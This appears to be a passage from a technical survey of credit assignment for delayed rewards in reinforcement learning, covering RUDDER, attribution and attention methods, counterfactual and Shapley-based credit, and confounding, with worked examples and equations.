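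The Atari experiments also required shortcuts to save computation. The network trains on chunks of 512 steps and treats the start of each chunk as the start of an episode. If the game continues beyond the chunk, the agent's value estimate replaces the missing future reward, so an error in that estimate becomes part of the training target. Within a chunk, the training signal travels back at most 128 steps.

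A quality score then determines how much the agent relies on the redistributed reward. The score is 1 if the last forecast is exact and falls to 0 when its error reaches a fifth of the largest possible error. This protects the agent from a predictor that gets the outcome badly wrong, but the score does not depend on where the credit went, so the predictor in the table would score 1.

### Results on 52 Atari games

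Arjona-Medina and colleagues compared PPO, a standard algorithm for training policies, with and without RUDDER on 52 Atari games. Each agent trained for 200 million game frames, with three random seeds per game. PPO with RUDDER had the higher average score at the end of training in 29 games, and PPO alone did in 23. A fair coin would come up heads at least 29 times in 52 tosses about a quarter of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence that RUDDER improves on PPO.

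The evidence is stronger in the four games selected for their delayed rewards. The final score rose from 56 to 192 in Bowling, from 616 to 1,827 in Solaris, from 820 to 1,350 in Venture, and from 1,616 to 4,770 in Seaquest. In Bowling, the redistributed reward went to the actions that steered the ball toward the pins.

They attribute most of the failures to the LSTM, and in two games they blame the errors described above:

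| Game | Final score, PPO alone | Final score, with RUDDER | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 | Spurious redistributed rewards |
| Double Dunk | −0.3 | −5.1 | Explaining away |
| Qbert | 28,763 | 16,631 | Overfitting to the first levels |
| Breakout | 430 | 352 | Slow learning |

The paper's results therefore include at least one concrete case of the spurious rewards it warns about. But the diagnosis is brief and includes no estimate of how much of the loss in Hero the spurious rewards caused. The list of examples also omits some large losses, such as the drop in Gopher's score from 102,916 to 23,367. With three seeds per game, some of the smaller differences in either direction may be noise.

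### Other ways to read credit from a predictor

Subtracting consecutive forecasts is one form of *contribution analysis*, which estimates how much each input contributed to a network's output. Arjona-Medina and colleagues consider two alternatives that work backward from the final forecast.

Integrated gradients compares the actual input $x$ with a baseline $\tilde{x}$, such as an episode in which every event is missing. It moves gradually from the baseline to the input and adds up how strongly the output $F$ responds to each part along the way. The contribution of input $i$ is

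$$(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\tilde{x} + u(x-\tilde{x})\big)\,du .$$

The contributions sum to the difference between the two outputs, but they depend on the choice of baseline.

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the units that contributed. In the version for LSTMs, an input that supplied 80% of a memory cell's content gets 80% of that cell's relevance. Positive and negative contributions can cancel, so the researchers designed an LSTM in which all contributions are positive. The gates get no relevance even though they affect the output, and the paper acknowledges that this may cause inconsistencies.

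Both methods use later parts of the episode to score an earlier step, so the same action can receive different rewards depending on what follows. With integrated gradients, the variance can exceed that of the original task. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore prefer forecast differences.

The methods can disagree about a single predictor. Suppose a lamp always lights up after the agent takes the key, and the return is 1. One predictor adds both events into a memory cell and caps its output at 1, so either event is enough. Another predictor reads only the lamp. Both fit the data perfectly. Another simple method, leave-one-out, removes one event from the input and measures how far the forecast falls. The credits in a successful episode are:

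| How credit is measured | Predictor that accepts either event | Predictor that reads only the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast differences | Key 1, lamp 0 | Key 0, lamp 1 |
| Leave-one-out | Key 0, lamp 0 | Key 0, lamp 1 |
| Integrated gradients, from an empty episode | Key 0.5, lamp 0.5 | Key 0, lamp 1 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Key 0.5, lamp 0.5 | Key 0, lamp 1 |
| Intervening in the game itself | Key 1, lamp 0 | Key 1, lamp 0 |

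For the lamp-only predictor, all four methods correctly identify the event the network used, but that event is the wrong one to credit. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore no evidence that the credit is right. Only the last row requires a test in the game, in which someone breaks the lamp and sees whether the door still opens.

If the network has learned accurate forecasts for every step, forecast differences credit the earliest reliable sign of success, whether or not that sign is a cause. This is an advantage when the key comes before the lamp, because a forecast made between the two can be accurate only if it uses the key. If the lamp comes first, however, the forecast rises at the lamp and the key gets no credit.

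### Credit from attention

Transformers combine information from different positions using *attention weights*. A large weight means that much of the information at one position enters the calculation at another. The weight doesn't show whether that information raises or lowers the forecast, so attention weights need further processing before they can serve as credit.

Holmes and Chi (2025), in *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards*, train a small transformer to predict the return of an episode. To score a step, they set the attention weights of all other steps to zero in the final calculation and use the resulting output as the step's reward. These rewards need not add up to the return. Holmes and Chi acknowledge that only practical results justify the method.

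The method did well in 10 of 13 combinations of task and learning algorithm when it used data from agents in training. With small data sets of random behaviour, it beat the delayed reward in seven combinations and did worse in two. These experiments measure how well the agent plays, and an agent can play well even if some of its credit is spurious.

Methods for teams of agents use attention more indirectly. *Agent-Temporal Attention for Reward Redistribution in Episodic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran, 2022) uses it to relate each agent's observations to earlier ones and to those of its teammates. A separate network then turns the combined information into step rewards, so the attention weights are not the credit. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on this design, but also gives the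 model the final observation and action and makes every step reward a positive fraction of the episode's reward. As a result, even irrelevant or harmful actions receive some reward in a successful episode.

*AttnSR* (2026) assigns credit in multi-step language-model agents using the acting model's attention instead of a return predictor's. It measures how strongly each message attends to each earlier one and passes relevance backward from the final step. How the outcome compares with a running average then helps set the sign and size of the rewards. The attention scores show which earlier steps the agent drew on when it wrote later ones. But if an agent attends closely to a misleading search result and succeeds for other reasons, the step that produced that result would still share the credit.

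### Tests against sampled values and known causes

*RREDCoT* compares attribution methods with a more direct measure of credit, which involves sampling several completions from a point in a language model's reasoning and recording how often they reach the right answer. A rise in that rate from one point to the next indicates that the segment in between helped. Leave-one-out and gradient-based attributions correlated strongly with each other, but *RREDCoT*'s own redistribution came closest to the sampled values, especially late in the trace.

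The likely reason is that the attribution methods had no information about the correct answer. They measured what influenced the model's text rather than what made its answer right. *RREDCoT* speculates that this criticism also applies to attention weights, which the experiment did not include.

The sampled values are also estimates. Their standard deviation fell below 0.1 after about five samples per point. If two independent estimates each have a standard deviation of 0.1, their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.14, which is enough to hide a small contribution. Sampling for 30 competition problems, with up to 40 segments each, took 100 GPU-hours.

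The redistribution measures progress partly by how probable a reference solution becomes. This introduces its own systematic error, because a step toward a different but equally correct solution can lower the score. *RREDCoT* assumes such cases are rare in mathematics, but acknowledges that the estimates could be "nonsensical" when several diverse solutions are plausible.

Small games allow a stricter test because the experimenter knows the true cause. Holmes and Chi modified CliffWalking, a simple grid game, by adding a reward of 100 for reaching the final state. Some episodes then had a positive return, and a credit model could wrongly give a positive reward to a state before the goal. An agent trained on that reward would enter the state repeatedly without finishing. Holmes and Chi report that LSTM-based methods have this problem, but only briefly and without figures.

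*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* tested RUDDER on a watch-repair task in which a single decision at the start determines a return that arrives 50 steps later. Over 20 random seeds, RUDDER needed an average of 3,327 episodes to learn the task, and its slowest run took 10,936. The paper's own method averaged 1,532. These figures measure only learning speed. RUDDER may have been slower because it assigned reward to irrelevant steps or because its LSTM needed longer to train. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing the redistributed reward at the first decision with the rewards at later steps, which should be zero except where chance changes the expected return.

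## Luck credited to actions, and counterfactual corrections

Chance changes the expected return whenever it leads the agent to a better or worse state. A perfect return predictor tracks these changes, so its forecast rises after good luck just as it rises after a good decision. RUDDER turns every rise into a reward and credits it to whatever action the agent takes at that step.

Suppose an agent enters a building and a fair coin sends it to a rich room or a poor one. The rich room adds 10 to the final return. In either room the agent then presses one of two buttons, and the left one adds 1. The current policy presses each button half the time, so the expected return before the coin toss is 5.5. RUDDER's forecast takes in the new state and the new action together, which gives these rewards for the button step:

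| Room and button | Final return | Redistributed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rich, left | 11 | 5.5 |
| Rich, right | 10 | 4.5 |
| Poor, left | 1 | −4.5 |
| Poor, right | 0 | −5.5 |

The useless right button earns 4.5 in the rich room, and the useful left button loses 4.5 in the poor one.

### Why the ranking of actions survives

With no discounting and no rewards along the way, the change in a perfect forecast splits into two parts:

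$$Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)-Q^\pi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}) = \big[Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)-V^\pi(s_t)\big] + \big[V^\pi(s_t)-Q^\pi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big].$$

The first bracket is the advantage of the new action, which is 0.5 for left and −0.5 for right in both rooms. The second is the luck of arriving in $s_t$, which Pan and Schölkopf attribute to nature. It is 5 in the rich room and −5 in the poor one. The button's reward therefore includes luck from the coin flip, which happened before the agent pressed anything.

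Theorem 3 in the RUDDER paper describes what happens on average. Under the ideal redistribution, the expected reward for an action is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t] = Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) - \psi^\pi(s_t), \qquad \psi^\pi(s_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[Q^\pi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\mid s_t\big].$$

The term $\psi^\pi(s_t)$ averages the previous action value over all the ways of reaching $s_t$. Because it does not depend on $a_t$, it lowers the reward of every action in a state by the same amount and does not change their order. In both rooms $\psi^\pi$ is 5.5, and left earns exactly 1 more than right.

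This works because the policy chooses from the current state alone. Suppose the agent can reach a room by a hard route, where the previous action's value was 2, or an easy one, where it was 8. If the agent remembers the route and mostly presses left after the hard one, left will get more credit for lucky arrivals, regardless of what the button does. Hidden factors that affect both actions and returns cause a similar error.

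RUDDER assigns the effect of luck that occurs after an action to a later step, so its simplest learning rule doesn't credit that luck to the action. PPO does, because it also counts later rewards.

### When luck still misleads

The theorem concerns averages, and results from a few episodes can differ greatly from them. Suppose the agent presses each button ten times and compares the average rewards without separating the rooms. The right button looks better if it is pressed in the rich room at least two more times than the left button. This happens about 25% of the time, and the average rewards tie another 16% of the time.

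Comparing the buttons within each room would eliminate this error, since nothing random happens after the toss. But an agent in a large environment rarely visits the same state twice, so it relies on a network to classify which states are alike. When the network gets this wrong, some of the luck is still credited to actions.

More data does not help a method based only on what happened before good returns. Suppose a safe button always gives a reward of 1, and a gamble gives 10 in 5% of cases and nothing otherwise. The gamble's average reward is 0.5, half that of the safe button, yet every episode with a return of 10 contains the gamble.

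Upside-down reinforcement learning can make this error. *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) describes it as learning which actions go with which future returns and selecting actions directly from that model. With a target of 10, an accurate model would choose the gamble every time, and more data would only make it more certain. To judge the gamble properly, a method has to count the 95% of cases in which the gamble failed.

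### A spread for every step

One response to luck is to model it as uncertainty. The likelihood method of Xiao and Jiao scores step $i$ by

$$\log \sigma_i + \frac{(\tilde r_i - \mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2},$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the step's reward, and $\tilde r_i$ is the part of the return left over for it. For a given error, the loss is lowest when $\sigma_i$ equals the size of that error. A large $\sigma_i$ also shrinks the updates to the mean, so the model changes its mind less in noisy regions.

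The work is also titled *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation*. A Gaussian process is a joint normal distribution over a whole function, and it would correlate the rewards of similar state-action pairs. In the 2025 version, however, the sampled noise is independent across steps.

The learned spread does not show where the luck occurred. For example, if every episode contains the key but the lock jams one time in five, the return is 5 or 0, with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. If these episodes also contain the same steps, the loss treats the steps symmetrically, and minimising it gives each a standard deviation of 2. Picking up the key and crossing the apple room then look as uncertain as opening the door. Only episodes with different steps could help the model identify the lock as the source of the luck.

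Xiao and Jiao also describe a version for lopsided rewards, such as rewards that are usually moderate but occasionally an extreme loss. Their experiments compare the symmetric version only with randomized return decomposition, on six simulated control tasks. The symmetric version usually learned faster and reached higher returns. None of the experiments varies the amount of luck.

### Subtracting luck in hindsight

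Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, describe a one-step game in which luck affects the return much more than the action does. A fair coin $U$ and the action $X$ are each 0 or 1, and the return is $100U + X$. Choosing 1 instead of 0 always adds exactly 1 to the return, but the return has a standard deviation of about 50. With 5,000 trials of each action, the standard error of the difference between their averages is about 1, as large as the effect.

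If the agent sees the coin afterwards, it can do much better. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment*, which Mesnard, Weber and colleagues published in 2021, builds on this idea. It compares the return $G_t$ with a baseline that already knows about the luck:

$$G_t - \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid S_t, \Phi_t].$$

Here $\Phi_t$ is a learned summary of what happened after the action. If $\Phi_t$ is the coin and the policy is random, the baseline is 100.5 after heads and 0.5 after tails. Choosing 1 then gets a credit of 0.5 and choosing 0 gets −0.5 in every episode.

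The summary must not reveal the action. If $\Phi_t$ contained the return itself, the credit would be zero, because a return of 101 can come only from heads and action 1, so the baseline would also be 101. If the summary instead contains the coin and a signal that identifies the action correctly three times in four, the average difference in credit between the actions falls from 1 to 0.75. Mesnard and colleagues therefore train the summary to predict the return while keeping it independent of the action, given the state.

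This condition limits the kinds of luck that the method can remove. The summary can include the result of a coin toss that happens whatever the agent does. But if the coin is tossed only when the agent places a bet, the summary has to leave the result out, because the presence of any result reveals that the agent bet.

### Would the reward have come anyway?

COCOA, short for Counterfactual Contribution Analysis, works on one reward at a time. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, ask how much more likely an action makes a rewarding outcome than the policy's usual behaviour does. For an action $a$ in state $s$ and a later outcome $u$, the contribution is

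$$w(s,a,u) = \frac{\sum_{k\ge 1} p^\pi(U_{t+k}=u \mid s,a)}{\sum_{k\ge 1} p^\pi(U_{t+k}=u \mid s)} - 1 = \frac{p^\pi(a \mid s,u)}{\pi(a\mid s)} - 1 .$$

The second form compares the probability that the agent took action $a$, given the outcome, with the probability that the policy gave to $a$ beforehand. A model can learn the first probability from recorded episodes, so this form needs no alternative episodes.

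Under the earlier policy for the key game, the probability of the door reward is 0.8 with the key and 0.4 overall, so taking the key contributes $0.8/0.4 - 1 = 1$ and leaving it contributes −1. If the apples are equally plentiful with or without the key, the key's contribution to each apple reward is 0, so luck in the apple room does not affect the key's credit.

The contributions enter the policy update as weights on later rewards:

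$$\sum_{t} \Big[\nabla \log \pi(A_t\mid S_t)\,R_t + \sum_a \nabla \pi(a\mid S_t)\sum_{k\ge 1} w(S_t,a,U_{t+k})\,R_{t+k}\Big],$$

where $\nabla$ stands for the change in the policy's parameters that raises the quantity after it. The update covers actions that the agent did not take as well as the one it did. Meulemans and colleagues prove that it is correct on average if the contributions are exact and the outcome $u$ contains everything needed to predict its reward.

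That condition still leaves open which outcome to use. Hindsight Credit Assignment, the 2019 method that COCOA builds on, uses the whole future state as the outcome. Suppose the screen at the door shows which apples the agent left behind. Only an agent that ate a particular apple can reach a screen where that apple is missing. Eating the apple therefore gets positive credit for the door reward, although the door would have opened anyway.

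In the extreme case, every sequence of actions leads to its own final state. Once that state is known, the probability of the action actually taken is 1 and that of every other action is 0. The contributions become $1/\pi(A_t\mid S_t) - 1$ for the action taken and −1 for the rest. Since the policy's probabilities always add up to 1, their changes add up to 0, and the weighted sum reduces to

$$\sum_a \nabla\pi(a\mid S_t)\,w\,R_{t+k} = \nabla\log\pi(A_t\mid S_t)\,R_{t+k}.$$

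This is the update of REINFORCE, the basic policy-learning method that reinforces every action with all the reward that follows it. Even a perfect hindsight model therefore provides no benefit here. The update is still correct on average, so these spurious contributions slow learning without changing the best policy.

Meulemans and colleagues define the outcome as either the reward itself or a learned description of the object that provided it. For tasks with one decision at the start and one reward at the end, they prove that using a less detailed outcome never increases the variance of the update, as long as the outcome still predicts the reward. Using the reward alone gives the lowest variance, and REINFORCE gives the highest. They tested longer tasks with random trees in which different paths could lead to the same state. When no paths merged, crediting actions for reaching states had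 the same variance as REINFORCE. The variance fell as more paths merged, and fell further when they grouped outcomes with equal rewards.

However, the reward alone can be too coarse an outcome. Suppose each apple also gives a reward of 5 and the agent always collects ten. It then expects 10.8 rewards of 5 with the key and 10.4 on average, so the key contributes only $10.8/10.4 - 1$, about 4%, to each. The average credit is still right, but nearly all of it now comes from apples. If the number of apples collected varies, so does the credit for the key. Describing the outcome in a way that separates doors from apples avoids this problem. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (Schubert, 2022) instead kept states as outcomes but dropped the variables that a known causal graph marks as irrelevant, which improved learning on several small tasks with added noise variables.

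### Noise in the immediate reward

COCOA applies its contributions only to later rewards. The first term of its update multiplies the immediate reward, $R_t$, by the plain REINFORCE factor. Ramesh and colleagues found that noise in this term can overwhelm everything else, even with a perfect hindsight model.

In one version of the Umbrella task, only the first of 50 actions matters. The reward at the last step is 0.02 if that action was right and −0.02 if it was wrong. The reward at every earlier step is either −0.08 or 0.12, at random. These random rewards add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.7 to the return, while the right first action raises it by only 0.04. Over ten runs with exact contributions, COCOA learned the right first action much more slowly than a modified version, R-HCA.

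R-HCA weights the immediate reward the same way as later ones. A payment of 0.12 is equally likely after either action, so seeing it does not change the probability that the agent took either one. The reward therefore has no effect on the update. COCOA instead reinforces whichever action the agent took just before the payment.

In a one-step test with two equally likely actions, the rewards averaged 0.5 for one action and −0.5 for the other, with a standard deviation of 5. The variance of the update over 1,000 samples was 5.99 for COCOA and 0.11 for R-HCA. Ramesh and colleagues prove that R-HCA's variance is never higher than COCOA's in one-step problems, or in tasks whose only reward comes at the end. In other tasks it can be higher, because COCOA's noisy immediate term may happen to offset noise in the later rewards.

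### Replaying an episode with other actions

Li and colleagues object that hindsight methods judge each action in isolation, although actions often succeed only together. They instead replay the episode with some actions replaced by those of a baseline policy, which in training is the agent's current policy. If $Y$ is the original return and $Y^{Z}$ the return after replacing the set of actions $Z$, the replacement lowers the return by $f(Z) = Y - Y^{Z}$.

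They divide this loss with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain among players. An action's share is the extra loss from replacing it, averaged over the orders in which one could replace all $T$ actions:

$$\phi_t = \sum_{Z \,\not\ni\, t} \frac{|Z|!\,(T-|Z|-1)!}{T!}\,\big[f(Z\cup\{t\}) - f(Z)\big].$$

The shares always add up to the loss from replacing every action.

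A game with two actions is enough to work through the formula. The agent first chooses the skill room or the luck room. The luck room tosses a fair coin at once for a reward of 1, and the second action there has no effect. In the skill room, the second action earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The policy chooses at random both times. These are the average replayed returns for an episode won by skill and one won by luck:

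| Actions replaced | Episode won by skill | Episode won by luck |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| First | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Second | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.75 |

In the second row, the fresh choice is the same as the original half the time, and the replay then repeats the original win. Otherwise the agent lands in the other room, where the average return is 0.5. With two actions, both weights in the formula are one half. For the win by skill, the losses are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5, so

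$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(0.25-0) + \tfrac12(0.5-0.5) = 0.125, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.5-0) + \tfrac12(0.5-0.25) = 0.375.$$

For the win by luck, $\phi_1$ is 0.25 and $\phi_2$ is 0. The method correctly gives no credit to the second action, even though it came just before the end of a winning episode.

The credit for the first action is less clear. Li and colleagues argue that it should be higher on the skill path than on the luck path, and report that their method achieves this. In the two-action game, the first action gets 0.125 in a win by skill and 0.25 in a win by luck. Its credit is higher on the skill path only after averaging over the coin, because a loss by bad luck gives −0.25 and brings the luck path's average to 0. Under this random policy, both rooms are worth 0.5, so changing the first choice would not change the expected return. The first action's average credit is indeed 0 in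 each room once losing episodes are counted too.

### The policy-preservation theorem

Li and colleagues prove that replacing the original rewards with these credits preserves the optimal policies. The credits in an episode add up to its return minus the return of a replay in which the baseline chooses every action. If the baseline stays fixed, the replay's average return is the same for every policy, so maximising total credit also maximises the true return.

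The baseline must stay fixed in that comparison. If it always matches the policy being evaluated, the original and the replay have the same average return, so the expected total is zero for every policy. Learning remains possible because each update treats the baseline as a constant. The theorem also requires a policy that depends only on the state, and the agent must not discount the credits a second time.

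One step of the proof is weaker than the stated result. The argument covers updates that pair every action with the episode's total credit, but the lemma pairs each action only with its own credit. In the skill room, the right second action earns 0.375 and the wrong one −0.375, a difference of 0.75 instead of the true 1. The missing 0.25 comes from the first action's credit, which is 0.125 or −0.125 depending on what the agent does next. An algorithm that counts only rewards from the current step onward, as the paper's does, leaves out this 0.25. The update still points in the right direction in this game, but the proof does not guarantee that it will elsewhere.

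Li and colleagues also assume that the replay shares the original episode's random events as long as its state and action match the original ones, and draws new events when they differ. They point out that any environment can be described this way without changing its probabilities. But the description affects the credit for a single episode. In their game with return $100U + X$, they hold the coin fixed when the action changes, and the effect is exactly 1. Their published replay procedure would toss the coin again, so the comparison would contain most of the luck it was supposed to remove.

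### SkillLuck and the Combinatorial Lock

SkillLuck is a 100-step task in which the first action selects a skill branch or a luck branch. On the skill branch, only the final action matters. On the luck branch, a coin flip determines a reward given near the start. This reward is scaled so that the skill branch is worth twice as much to an agent that has learned the right final action. Random noise also affects the reward at every step. Li and colleagues combined their credits with PPO and a replay memory that favours parts of an episode with large credits. They compared this with PPO, REINFORCE and eight credit assignment methods, including RUDDER, COCOA, Synthetic Returns and Counterfactual Credit Assignment. They ran every condition with 50 random seeds and a limit of 3,000 episodes.

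Without noise, several other methods did as well or better. Li and colleagues attribute their method's small shortfall to using only one replay per episode, which gives a rough estimate of the credit. With a noise standard deviation of 3, their method succeeded more often than any other and, among successful runs, learned fastest. PPO and REINFORCE failed. The main text lists and compares only noise levels of 0 and 3, but the results caption also lists 10, 30 and 100.

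Noise of 3 per step gives the return a standard deviation of about 29 over 100 steps, while the two branches differ by about 0.45. Even if an agent already knew the right final action and split all 3,000 episodes equally between the branches, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.

Li and colleagues attribute their method's lead to shared noise, which cancels when the replay is subtracted from the original. That explanation fits later actions better than the choice of branch, because once a replay takes the other branch, its states no longer match the original ones and the published procedure resamples all the remaining noise. The special replay memory may account for some of the lead, but the paper reports no separate test of it in SkillLuck.

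A simpler game in the appendix, the Fork task, also has 100 steps, and only the first affects the final reward. With a noise level of 10 and 1,000 runs per condition, the new method succeeded in every run, REINFORCE in about 58%, and PPO in about 5%. Li and colleagues note that REINFORCE drifted at random, so its successes are weak evidence of learning.

The Combinatorial Lock tests delay and contains no luck. The agent has to choose the correct action up to 25 times in a row for a reward of 1. At every position it can take a shortcut, which ends the episode with a reward worth about half as much after discounting. Each run started with one perfect episode in memory, so the agent did not have to discover the solution. Over 20 seeds per length, every competing method had collapsed by 15 steps, and only the new method with its special memory succeeded beyond 10. The new method failed when that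 memory was removed, and PPO failed even when given it. Performance also fell on the longest chains, because a replay with random replacements rarely completes the lock and so usually returns nothing useful.

These results required extra simulation. One replay per episode doubles the number of steps, but in SkillLuck the method needed at least four times fewer episodes, so it still used fewer steps in total. In the Combinatorial Lock it used 16 replays per episode, which meant 17 times the usual number of steps per episode. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it needed fewer episodes there but not less total simulation.

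In a demonstration in DoorKey, a small grid game with a key, a door and a goal, the choice of baseline changed how credit was spread across the steps. With a random baseline, the credit was almost equal across the 13 steps of a perfect episode, since a random agent would probably fail at any of them. With a baseline that can walk to the goal but never uses the key or the door, the steps after the door got almost nothing. With both baselines, picking up the key got about as much credit as opening the door.

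### Without a way back to past states

All these replays require a simulator that can return to an earlier state, which Li and colleagues name as a limitation. This requirement rules out many of the applications that motivate work on delayed rewards, such as podcast recommendation, where nobody can return a listener to last month and recommend a different show. Written reasoning is a partial exception, because a language model can resume from any saved point in its text.

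A learned model of the environment could replace the simulator, but its errors would become errors in credit. Even an accurate model may not determine the correct credit. Suppose one machine tosses a single coin and adds the result to the payout of whichever button is pressed, while another has a separate coin for each button. If a person can press only one button per round, the two machines produce the same data. But after a win of 101 with action 1, the alternative would have paid 100 on the first machine and 50 on average on the second. The counterfactual credit for that round is therefore 1 on the first machine and 51 on the second, and records of ordinary play cannot show which is correct.

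The average effect is 1 on both machines, and the agent can estimate it without replays because its own random choices serve as an experiment, provided it observes whatever influenced them. Counterfactual Credit Assignment and COCOA estimate such averages from fewer episodes. Both learn from recorded play, but their hindsight models describe a particular policy, so the models become outdated as the agent improves. Schubert found that the models were hard to keep current even in small games, and that extra training data from a different policy could make them worse.

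Ramesh and colleagues tested when this effort is worthwhile. In their Planned Catch task, a fruit falls down a grid 40 rows high, and the agent moves a paddle to catch it. The paddle freezes after a set number of steps, which lets the experimenters set the delay between the last useful action and the outcome. Every step before the end also gives a random reward unrelated to the fruit. When these rewards were very noisy and the paddle froze after four steps, R-HCA learned the task, while a standard actor-critic method, which passes credit back through learned values, almost completely failed. With a third as much noise, the actor-critic method did best for nearly all freezing times.

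It also did far better in Lunar Lander, where the agent receives frequent rewards for its speed, tilt and contact with the ground. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that too many factors influence each reward for a hindsight model to identify which action was responsible.

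## Confounded states and correlations created by the policy

A confounder influences both an event and the return. The error it causes remains however many episodes the credit model receives, whereas errors due to luck average out over many episodes.

### A light that marks easy levels

In a hypothetical game, half of the levels are easy. A blue light shines in every easy level and in no hard one, and the agent succeeds in 90% of the easy levels and 30% of the hard ones. The credit model's input includes the light but not the difficulty. If the model fits a constant plus a credit for the light, that credit is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. All of it is spurious, because switching the light on or off does not affect the agent's success.

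Da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give general formulas for this gap. For the light $x$, the hidden difficulty $u$ and the return $R$, they become

$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid x]=\sum_u \mathbb{E}[R\mid x,u]\,P(u\mid x),\qquad \mathbb{E}[R\mid \mathrm{do}(x)]=\sum_u \mathbb{E}[R\mid x,u]\,P(u),$$

where $\mathrm{do}(x)$ means that someone sets the light by hand. The first formula gives 0.9 for a lit level, because all lit levels are easy. The second gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, whether the light is on or off.

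Recording the difficulty would not help if the light were on in every easy level and off in every hard one, because there would be no lit and unlit levels of the same difficulty to compare. If the light were instead off in a fifth of the easy levels and on in a fifth of the hard ones, its apparent worth would be 0.78 − 0.42 = 0.36. Comparing lit and unlit levels of the same difficulty would then reduce this to zero.

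The spurious credit does not change the ranking of policies if the agent cannot control the light and the model gives the credit exactly once in every lit level. If that credit is 0.6, for example, each policy receives 0.3 extra on average, with some added noise. If the model instead gives a little credit for every step under the light, the agent can collect more by taking longer in easy levels.

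If the hard levels also have a switch that lights them, an agent trained only on credit has a reason to press it, because the model assigns 0.6 to a lit level whether or not the agent finishes it. If pressing the switch uses up the time needed to finish, the true success rate on hard levels falls from 30% to zero. A residual correction would subtract the 0.6 at the end, but methods that replace the true return have no such term. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that rewards learned from preferences can fail in a similar way when the data contain distractor features.

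Hidden difficulty can influence an agent's actions only through what the agent observes, which gives some protection from confounding when it collects its own data but not when it learns from records of other people's decisions. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues describe doctors who prescribe aggressive treatment when they sense a severe condition that the records don't show. Suppose half of the patients are severe cases, and doctors aggressively treat 80% of those and 20% of the mild cases. Aggressive treatment raises the recovery rate from 20% to 40% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones. In the records, however, 50% of aggressively treated patients recover, compared with 68% of the others, so a model fitted to the records would penalise the treatment even though it helps both groups. Generative Return Decomposition, which learns a causal graph of the rewards, assumes that no such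 hidden variable exists.

### Habits that come with skill

Training can create a confounder even when every level is the same. Suppose an early policy succeeds in 20% of its episodes and turns in a useless circle in 10% of them. A later policy succeeds in 80% and turns in a circle in 90%. Within each policy, the circle makes no difference. The replay buffer holds 100 episodes from each:

| | Early policy | Later policy | Both together |
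|---|---|---|---|
| Successes with the circle | 2 of 10 | 72 of 90 | 74 of 100 |
| Successes without it | 18 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 26 of 100 |

A model that fits a constant plus a credit for the circle gives the circle 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48. The confounder is the agent's skill, which improved while the habit became more common. If the model could also detect what made the later policy better, such as picking up a key, it could explain the returns without the circle. But when the improvement consists of many small adjustments that the model represents badly, the circle is a convenient marker of a skilled episode.

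The error can also grow, because an agent rewarded for the circle will perform it more often. If the later policy performs it in 100% of episodes instead of 90%, with no change in its success rate, the fitted credit rises from 0.48 to about 0.55. Equal sharing has the same weakness. It gives the circle 0.74, compared with 0.5 for a step that occurs in every episode.

This confounder can be measured, because the training program can record which version of the policy produced each episode. A credit model could fit a separate constant for each version, so that only differences between episodes from the same version determine the credit. In the example, the circle's credit would fall to zero. However, training may produce hundreds of versions with few episodes each, and a version that always performs an action has no episodes without it for comparison.

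### Policy confounding

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, defined a related problem that can arise within a single policy. Their definition concerns a *state representation* $\Phi(s)$, which keeps some of the variables in state $s$ and drops the rest. A policy $\pi$ confounds the representation if, for some state and action,

$$R^\pi(\Phi(s),a)\neq R^\pi(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a),$$

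or if the same mismatch occurs when predicting the next state. The left side is the reward in the states that the policy actually visits. On the right, $\mathrm{do}$ fixes the variables that the representation keeps and allows every state with those values, including states that the policy never reaches.

One of their examples is a corridor with a key near one end and a door at the other. The agent starts near the key, and after enough training it always collects the key before walking to the door. Being near the door then implies having the key, so the agent doesn't need to remember whether it picked the key up. If an experimenter starts the agent near the door without the key, its location no longer predicts the reward. Suau and colleagues prove that whenever a variable is required for the task in general but unnecessary under the policy, the policy confounds the representation that omits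 it. An irrelevant variable can even replace a relevant one. For example, if the agent always takes the same route, it can work out its location from a clock.

They tested this in three small grid worlds, with ten random seeds per condition. In the Frozen T-Maze, a green or purple signal at the start indicates which of two goals is correct. The agent learns a separate path for each colour and can then infer the correct goal from its location. The evaluation maze adds ice that pushes the agent from one path to the other. PPO, which trains on episodes from its current policy, first improved in this maze and then got worse as it settled on its preferred paths. Late in training, swapping the remembered signal when the agent was near the goals barely changed the policy's action probabilities, which confirms that it had stopped using the signal there.

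DQN, which learns from a replay buffer, performed well in both versions of all three tasks. When the buffer held 10,000 steps instead of 100,000, DQN's evaluation performance in the maze also fell, unless the agent kept taking random actions 10% of the time. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the decline in the maze but not in the corridor.

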